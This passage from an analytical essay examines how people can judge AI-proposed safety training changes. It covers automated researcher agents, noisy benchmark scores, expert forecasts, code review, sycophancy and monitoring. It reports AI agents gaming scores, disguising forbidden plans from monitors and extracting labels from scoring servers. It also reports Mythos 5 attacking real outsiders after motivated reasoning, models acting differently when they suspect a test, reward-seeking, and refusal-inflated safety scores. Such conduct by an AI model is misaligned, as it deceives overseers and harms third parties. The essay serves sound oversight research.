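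A larger version with jailbreaks had similar results. Three teams each tried to raise their score on a different benchmark, and all three succeeded. On benchmarks they had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. On two of the benchmarks, models also scored higher if they refused more. On one of these, methods that failed a separate check for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed.

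### Twenty-eight researchers with no second try

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They recruited 28 researchers with at least a year in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the ten failures. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The team implemented every idea and trained the model three times with each.

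The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The size of the agents' lead over the researchers depends on which results are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the researchers closed 20%, but the first figure averages the best methods from several runs and the second averages all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68% of the gap on the safety benchmarks, compared with 82% for the agents' winning method in the main run.

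For reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero. Under these rules, a zero can mean that an idea failed completely, made no progress on just one benchmark, or damaged the model's other abilities too much. A researcher who saw the result could perhaps have fixed the problem in an afternoon. But the researchers never saw any results, whereas the agents saw one after each attempt, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

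Another test compared 30 runs that each started from one of the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The remaining human contribution was mostly choosing what to measure.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The trial closest to an AI developer's own practice used two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to its 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

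In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That dataset contained about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic estimates that this was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, although production training has to address far more than ten failures.

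The 65% figure is weaker evidence than the results on small models, where Petri was an independent test. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri audit score that produced this figure, so it includes any gains specific to that auditor and judge. Anthropic has also not tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would go through.

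To limit side effects, Chen and colleagues rejected any dataset that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests. In one of two week-long runs on open models, the best accepted version of a model with 32 billion parameters scored 21.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of ten kinds of harm. Another version scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten, but largely by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones, so the researchers rejected it. Every version that scored between those two failed the same check.

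Without that check, a reviewer going by the score would have picked the model that refused too much. The accepted winner also only barely passed. The limit for refusals was 1.024, on a scale where lower is better. The winner's estimate was 1.047, which is over the limit, but it passed because the lower end of its confidence interval just reached 1.024. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner cleared the limit by 0.001. Hundreds of attempts to raise a score will tend to produce results close to whatever limits people have set, and some will pass by luck.

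### The best of 150 noisy scores

Luck also affects the main score, as it did when automated methods picked the best of about 100 prompts. If 150 methods are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the top score will exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard errors on average. The average excess is about 2.2 standard errors for the best of 50 methods and about 0.8 for the best of three.

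For example, suppose there are four benchmarks of 200 questions each, about the usual size in the August study. Suppose also that the untrained model scores 50% on all of them and that every method's true effect is to close half of the gap to 100%, raising accuracy to 75%. The standard error on one benchmark is about 3 percentage points, or 6% of the gap. Averaging over four benchmarks halves that to 3% of the gap. The best of 150 methods would appear, by chance, to close 58% of the gap.

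Real methods differ in quality, so part of the top method's lead is usually real. The methods also answer the same questions, so their errors are partly shared, which reduces the inflation. The bias cannot explain a rise from zero to 82%, but it can easily produce a lead of a few points over the runner-up. It also affects the comparison with the human researchers, because for deception the agents had 163 attempts and the humans had six. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' figure upwards.

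The geometric mean makes the problem worse when one of the scores is near zero. Suppose a method closes 0.9, 0.8 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks, and the third has 200 questions and a baseline of 50%. One standard error of good luck would raise the 0 to 0.07 and the overall score from 0 to 0.37, even though the method hadn't improved. The agents noticed that luck could raise their scores, and most of the cheating that the monitors caught consisted of resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better result.

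A fresh test of the winner removes most of this bias, provided that nobody uses that test to choose the winner. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, using 100 Petri conversations each, scored so that lower is safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
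| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle. On deception, the top-ranked method was no better than the median method, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The method near the bottom had a positive benchmark score but left the model significantly more dishonest under audit than no training did.

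Four methods for each of two failures provide little evidence about the exact shape of the curve. Further benchmark gains may stop mattering past a certain point, or the small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Returns may also continue, but too slowly to detect with so few methods.

### Drops too small for the check to see

Every method also had to pass a capability check, because a safety fix is no use if it ruins the model's general ability. The check used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts that test whether the model follows precise instructions, such as a required format. A method failed if, on any of these three tests, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's.

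That is a lenient rule. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the half-width of the interval is

*w* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 70% accuracy on 200 prompts, *w* is 6.4 percentage points. The two intervals stop overlapping only when the drop exceeds 2*w*, or nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points, and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. A standard test of the difference between two independent scores would need a drop of only √2 × *w*, or 9 points here. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt would usually detect even smaller drops.

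General knowledge was flat or better for eight of the ten winning methods, and maths for seven. Instruction-following fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination). Because the check was lenient, all of those drops passed it, though most would probably have failed the standard test.

A sign test shows how unlikely ten falls would be by chance. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of ten falls out of ten would be

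(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

That figure assumes ten independent results, but the ten runs used only five base models, and three of the runs trained the same Qwen model. If that model scored unusually well by chance when the team measured its baseline, all three runs would show a fall for the same reason. Counting each base model as a single coin toss gives 1/32, which is much weaker evidence. But the five large falls occurred on four different models, so one lucky baseline can't explain them all. The winning methods also had to pass the check, which favours methods with lucky instruction-following scores, so the true losses may be slightly larger than measured.

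In several of these failures, the model gives in to something in its input, such as pressure from a user or a command hidden in a document. Training it to resist may also teach it to disregard harmless instructions. The agent that designed the deception method tried to prevent this by adding examples in which the model had to obey formatting instructions, but instruction-following still fell by about 10 points or more.

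A reviewer looking at the ten changes one at a time would have approved them all, since the evidence of a shared loss appears only when someone puts the results side by side. If a developer accepted several such changes to the same model in turn, comparing each version only with the previous one, the losses could also add up to a large drop in instruction-following without any single change failing the check. Comparing every version with the original model as well would catch that drop.

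Detecting a 5-point drop at two standard errors would take more questions, roughly 670 independent ones per version at 70% accuracy. The team kept the check small because it had to run within minutes for every method, but only the finalists need the larger test.

### Deciding without understanding the method

A reviewer can use scores like these to reject most proposals without reading them. If a method fails on one of the benchmarks, makes the model refuse harmless requests or lowers its maths score by 15 points, the reviewer can reject it almost regardless of its rationale. The reviewer can also conclude that a method improves the measured behaviour if it wins clearly on several different tests, including at least one not used in the search. The winning methods in the August study mostly meet that standard for the small models they changed.

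People still have to check the tests themselves. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to see whether the labels were right and whether the questions brought out the intended behaviour or merely confused the model. This takes little reading compared with reviewing the code and data behind 150 methods, and the same check serves for all of them. But it doesn't cover failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, or abilities that the capability check leaves out. The Sonnet 4 trial showed that a method also needs retesting on any much larger model.

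When several methods have done well, their exact ranking is a poor reason for choosing one. On the audit of deception, the median method did as well as the winner. Methods grew more complicated as the runs went on, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complicated ones scored little or no better. A reviewer can therefore often choose a simpler method from the upper half of the leaderboard, or the one that least harms instruction-following, and probably lose little or no safety.

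## Whether experts can judge a proposed change by reading it

Testing a change takes computing time, so somebody usually has to decide from a written proposal which changes are worth testing. Reading can also reveal problems that no test covers. Suppose an AI system proposes to reward a model whenever it admits that it is unsure. A reviewer may have to predict the proposal's effect, such as whether the model will make fewer false claims. The reviewer may also have to find a flaw, such as grading code that gives full marks to any answer containing "I'm not sure", or notice an omission, such as no plan to check that the model still answers easy questions.

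People could be good at one of these skills and bad at another. The studies below are all indirect evidence, because none of them had people judge a change that a model proposed to its own training or instructions. They cover research ideas, ordinary software, answers to questions and one training change made by people.

### Guessing which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers to guess which of two ideas had worked better. Each question gave a research goal, such as getting past a model's safety training, and described two methods from the same published paper without their results. The right answer was the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment, reasoning and agents. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair,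 spending about nine minutes on it. The researchers had published an average of 19 papers each.

The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the experts may have had some real skill. The other figures give little sign of it, though. Each expert agreed with the majority of their panel 75% of the time, which sounds like shared understanding. But five people tossing coins split 3–2 in 20 of 32 equally likely outcomes, 4–1 in 10 and 5–0 in 2. Counting their own votes, they would agree with the majority

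(3 × 20 + 4 × 10 + 5 × 2) / (5 × 32) = 69%

of the time. Taking only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raises the accuracy to 60%. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five coin-tossers would average nearly 70%.

The task was harder than most reviews in one way, because both methods had made it into a published paper and most hopeless ideas had already dropped out. A reviewer with an ordinary pile of proposals can probably reject some of them on sight. Mathematical complexity also often misled the experts when the more complex idea was the one that failed, and an AI proposer can add mathematics to a proposal with almost no effort.

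A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 of the same 45 right. Its lead of seven pairs could be luck, but the system also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. When it was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored only 48%, so the more accurate version gives no reasons for a reviewer to check. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models can learn to forecast as well as the largest ones, but it does not measure how much such forecasts help people choose ideas.

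The April study offers similar evidence. Wen and colleagues chose the problem and built the test, yet their agents succeeded in many directions that the team had expected to fail. They don't give a count or mention writing down their expectations beforehand, so this is an anecdote. Claude also had trouble predicting what would work. When it wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many sounded principled but did not work, and agents that had to use them did much worse than agents that could change course after an early result.

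### Ratings before and after the work

Experts usually read a proposal and rate it, rather than choosing between two ideas with no other information. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such ratings hold up after someone has carried out the ideas. They used 24 ideas generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 written by human experts, all about new ways of prompting language models. Reviewers had rated the written proposals in an earlier study.

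Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. The researchers spent about 100 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers rated the papers and code without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed each idea.

| Average rating out of 10 | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished work | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished work |
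|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

When reviewers read only the proposals, they rated the AI ideas more than a point higher for effectiveness than the human ideas. After the projects were carried out, the human ideas scored slightly higher, though with 43 projects that difference could be chance. Ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, which is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.003 for effectiveness). The human ideas' ratings held steady on average, but ratings of individual ideas before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, which suggests that reviewers could not reliably pick out the good ones. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up rated less exciting than the rest.

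Some of the fall might have come from the researchers' changes to the plans, about three per project. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned evaluation by people with automatic scoring, but leaving those six out does not change the result. A likelier reason is that many reviewers had assumed the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". That is a reasonable comment on a proposal, but it doesn't predict whether the experiments will succeed. Asking reviewers to rate separately how much the change would matter if it worked and how likely it is to work would at least show which of the two they had in mind.

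The reviewers did not know which ideas came from the AI, so something in the proposals themselves made the AI's ideas look better than they were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models probably have better ideas but also write more persuasive proposals, so it's hard to say whether the gap between how good their ideas look and how good they are has narrowed.

### Finding flaws in code that passes its tests

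Reviewers do better when they can examine finished work. Much of the evidence comes from open-source software, where maintainers read each proposed change, called a pull request or PR, before merging it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives AI agents real problems from such projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes the tests.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

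The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. The maintainers therefore caught faults by reading that the tests had missed. They also read 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

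They also accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which other maintainers had once merged. METR corrects for this by dividing by 0.68, so that an AI model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted merge rates were still 24 points below the test scores on average. The correction assumes that maintainers never accept a bad fix. Suppose they accept 68% of good fixes and 10% of bad ones. If *g* is the true share of good fixes, then

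0.34 = 0.68*g* + 0.10(1 − *g*),

which gives a *g* of 0.41 instead of 0.50. If anything, the adjustment is generous to the AI models.

The 68% also shows the risk of relying on one reviewer. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the work that their own projects had accepted, although some standards may have changed since. Most of the disagreement was about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable. A single reviewer's verdict on a borderline change therefore depends a good deal on who the reviewer is.

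These conditions favoured the reviewers. They knew the projects well, and the human fixes for these problems changed only about 17 lines on average. An AI's change to a training method can be far longer, and its effects appear in a model's behaviour, not in the code. METR also treated the maintainers' verdicts as the standard, so the study can't show how many faults the maintainers missed.

### When wrong answers look right

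To measure how many errors people miss, researchers need material whose correctness is already known. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model usually grades the answers. This is a second model that has learned to imitate people's ratings.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged the model's output from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced it.

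| Task and source of the reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the model's answers were barely more correct, but the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. In the reading task, they found its invented evidence more convincing. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests. After this training, wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote. They were also harder to read, so students relied on those tests even more.

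For a while people cited this study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (ICLR Blogposts), found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the reading questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model never saw the passage at all. Under these conditions the model could not learn to answer correctly, and training could reward it only for sounding correct.

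The three reran one of the two reading set-ups with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. So the cuts explain why the model failed to improve, but they may not fully explain why it became misleading. The three did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, whose instructions had also been cut off in about a third of cases.

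The original researchers reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates evaluators with no time to read it. This fairly describes some training, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard and mentioned neither choice. It is now weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to a model.

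The evaluators' verdicts are still useful, because the dispute is over how the model came to write such answers. Most of the evaluators made more mistakes on the later version, though they spent at least as much time on it. Even before RLHF, students who could run the code approved 30% of the wrong programs. A reviewer of a training change would usually have more than ten minutes and more experience, so the exact figures won't carry over. But how hard an error is to spot depends on who or what wrote it, so a reviewer's record with one proposer may be a poor guide to their record with the next.

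Two other studies support the general worry about training on approval. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On shopping questions, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. In a human experiment on shopping advice, *RLHS* (2025) found that people were initially about as satisfied with a model trained on immediate ratings as with one trained on simulated hindsight. Their satisfaction with the first model dropped sharply when they rated it again in hindsight.

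### Noticing what is missing

Reviewers in an earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), noticed missing tests because they were looking for them, even though a missing test leaves no line of code to object to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its fixes and checked each for the same five kinds of failure, which included inadequate tests and missing documentation. None of the 15 was ready to merge.

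Four of those fixes had passed the projects' tests, which did not reveal that the work was incomplete. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one still had a fault in its main function. The fixes were still useful, since METR roughly estimated that they would take 26 minutes each to correct, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for people to do the tasks from scratch.

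Reviewers of research proposals did much worse at this. In the Stanford experiment, they almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons with existing methods, missing tests of which part of a method produces its effect, and heavy computing requirements. Reviewers of the finished projects often raised these points. Reviewers seem more likely to ask "compared with what?" when they see results than when they read a plan.

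A written list can prompt reviewers to ask the same question earlier. The software company Cognition has built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around such lists. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that maintainers write criteria for each task, covering correct behaviour, damage to other features, tidiness and the project's conventions. A fix that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero, however well it does on the rest. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* adds that ordinary tests can also reject good work, for instance by requiring the exact wording of an error message.

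The scores bring METR's results partly up to date. On the 100 hardest tasks, the best result in LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* in October 2026 was 54.6 out of 100, for Claude Opus 5.5. That is an average of marks, not the share of fixes a maintainer would merge, so it can't be compared directly with METR's figures. It does suggest that much newer models still leave maintainers plenty to object to on difficult work. (Cognition has since moved to a second version of the benchmark.)

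No list covers what its author has not thought of, as the April study found. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove shortcuts from their tests. In the coding task, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so that an agent couldn't guess from the difficulty alone. The agents found other routes:

- In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one.
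- In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. They also simply ran the code.
- On the scoring server, they changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

None of the authors had predicted any of this, and when they tried to close the gaps, the agents found new ones. Yet the authors say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. They did not time themselves, but the two observations are consistent. A reader can follow a finished method, whereas listing every way around a test means searching through possibilities that nobody has written down. It would make sense to let an agent attack a new test for a few days before using the test to approve anything.

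### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made the wrong decision about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In April 2025, the update had good scores, but some of OpenAI's own experts had doubts about it, and the company had to choose which to act on. Although people, not an AI, had designed the changes, a reviewer of AI-proposed training would face the same kind of decision.

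The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers noticed a change in tone and style and said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly named it during hands-on testing, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' unease and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the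 problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

The trial with users was less independent than it looked, because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. Good results therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked as designed. The testers' impression did not depend on those ratings, which was a reason to give it more weight than such a vague impression would usually get.

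It is hard to tell from one case how much more weight the testers' misgivings should have carried. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. If they often had, holding back every such release would delay many harmless updates. The company has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics look good. Short of cancelling the launch, OpenAI could also have asked the testers for the conversations that felt wrong, collected a few dozen more like them, and compared the old and new models' answers.

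## Telling a safety improvement from a change that weakens oversight

Comparing a model's old and new answers can show that tests detect less misbehavior, but it doesn't show why. The model may have improved, or the tests may now miss more of its misbehavior.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations and tests catch 80% of that misbehaviour, so testers measure 8%. An AI system then proposes two training changes. Change A cuts misbehaviour to 4% and leaves the tests as effective as before. Change B leaves misbehaviour at 10% but reduces the share that the tests catch to 32%. Testers would measure 3.2% after either change.

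| | Situations with misbehaviour | Share that tests catch | Measured rate | Misbehaviour that tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Change A | 4% | 80% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Change B | 10% | 32% | 3.2% | 6.8% |

A reviewer who goes by the measured rate would be equally happy with both changes, although B more than triples the misbehaviour that tests miss. The difficulty is that

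measured rate = true rate × detection rate,

which is one equation with two unknowns. Running the same test on more situations gives a more precise 3.2% and still doesn't separate them.

A second test can help the reviewer distinguish change A from change B. Suppose it catches half of the original model's misbehaviour, so it measures 5%. Under A it would measure 2%. Under B it would still measure 5%, provided that B hasn't weakened this test too. If B has cut both tests' detection rates by the same factor, the second test also measures 2%, and the reviewer still can't tell which kind of change was made. Two tests that would fail for different reasons are therefore much more useful than two similar ones.

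Detection can fall even if nobody changes the tests. A model may recognise a test and behave well only there, or stop writing down the reasoning that a monitor reads. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

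### A case with both explanations open

In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then checked whether other models would do something similar. They put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

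| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
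| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The large fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 could reflect a safety improvement or greater awareness of the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often and were better at naming the purpose of the exercise when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the fall to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI shared their findings with each other, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the fall.

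The reasons in the right-hand column don't show whether a model objected to attacking outsiders or had worked out what the exercise was for, since it would call the attack out of scope in either case. Looking only at runs where the model voiced no suspicion wouldn't show this either, because a model can suspect a test without writing so, and the scenarios that arouse no suspicion may differ in other ways.

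The column is more useful for GPT-5.5, which has the same perfect score as Opus 5.5 but mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles. The later, more capable OpenAI models in the table have rates of 7% and 32%. So a low rate can have a third cause, the model's inability to do the harm, which goes away as models improve.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, its output correctly described the tool results as fabricated. It might act more carefully if the target appeared real, although the attacks exceeded its instructions either way.

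### Mistakes, reward hacking and evasion

When a proposed change turns out to weaken oversight, the AI that proposed it may have made an honest mistake, engaged in reward hacking or tried to avoid detection, and each explanation requires different evidence.

Honest mistakes should sometimes strengthen oversight and sometimes weaken it, and a proposer that made one should act differently once it has the right facts. AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would do so after the model had reasoned that the maintainer of a software project was a simulated character. The researchers replayed the run from just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16 edits,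 it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

AISI listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They think the models were probably biased towards finishing the task, though they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

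Reasoning like this weakens oversight even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. According to the AISI researchers, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Reasoning that doesn't mention harm is no more reassuring. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the replays included explicit thoughts about harm to real people. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for signs of bad intent would have found nothing in many of the rest.

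Reward hacking usually leaves better evidence, because the gain disappears on a test where the shortcut doesn't work. In the August study of automated alignment researchers (AARs), an AI monitor read the record of every attempt after the runs had finished, and a second AI review confirmed the suspicious ones. Chen and colleagues report cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the method had not improved, calling this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked.

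In another 10 cases, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data while trying to get past the monitor, and in 8, they disguised a forbidden plan in the description they gave the reviewer. Some cases fit more than one category. These two kinds come closest to deliberate evasion, and the evidence was again in the agents' reasoning and in the differences between the plans and their descriptions.

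The 2.4% is also a measured rate, so it has the same weakness as the 3.2% above. The true figure is about 3% if the monitor caught 80% of the cheating, and about 7.5% if it caught 32%. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a proposer more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring or choose its runs selectively.

In the April study, agents exploited patterns in the data and extracted answers from the scoring server, but the study does not report how often. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies from different random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about 10 over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues found that with any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks came back.

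A harder search can make things worse even when the proposer follows every rule. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show this in a mathematical model in which a population chooses between two actions. The population grows fastest when the share *f* choosing the first action equals the probability *p* that this action succeeds. Any other share costs it

loss = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

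Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and *f* starts at 0.8, but the evaluator wrongly uses 0.7 as the target. As *f* moves from 0.8 to 0.7, the measured loss falls from 0.028 to zero, while the true loss roughly triples, from 0.037 to 0.116. Trying more variants only gets the population to the wrong answer sooner. The theorem concerns a very simple world, but this failure doesn't require anyone to cheat, and it could also happen to a diligent agent with a slightly wrong benchmark.

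A reviewer can reject a change without establishing the proposer's intent. Intent matters more in deciding whether to recheck the proposer's other submissions. If a good result came from a lucky rerun, the reviewer needs to retest that one method. If the agent described its change misleadingly, the reviewer has reason to go back over its other work.

### Training that teaches a model to please the grader

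Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce a change like B. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that predicts what the grader will reward and does that. Both get full reward, so training does not favor the first.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs. One of their experiments went as follows:

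1. The researchers made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.
3. Both copies got a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish.
4. The difference in how often the copies broke the promise measured the influence of the grader.

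The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. A reviewer who tested the late version only after it had learned that the grader rewards honesty would have recorded 9% and might well have called it trustworthy.

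The same trend appeared with preferences with no moral content, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while their response to differences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Explicit training in reward hacking also raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

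The exact rates need careful interpretation. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its starting rate, probably because both talked a lot about honesty, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone. Also, o3 is an old model by now, and it was tested here without the safety training that a released model gets. Højmark and colleagues still expect reward-seeking to increase in future models, because guessing what the grader wants works in almost any training environment. More varied training examples may not remove it, because a model that guesses correctly each time gets the same reward as an honest one.

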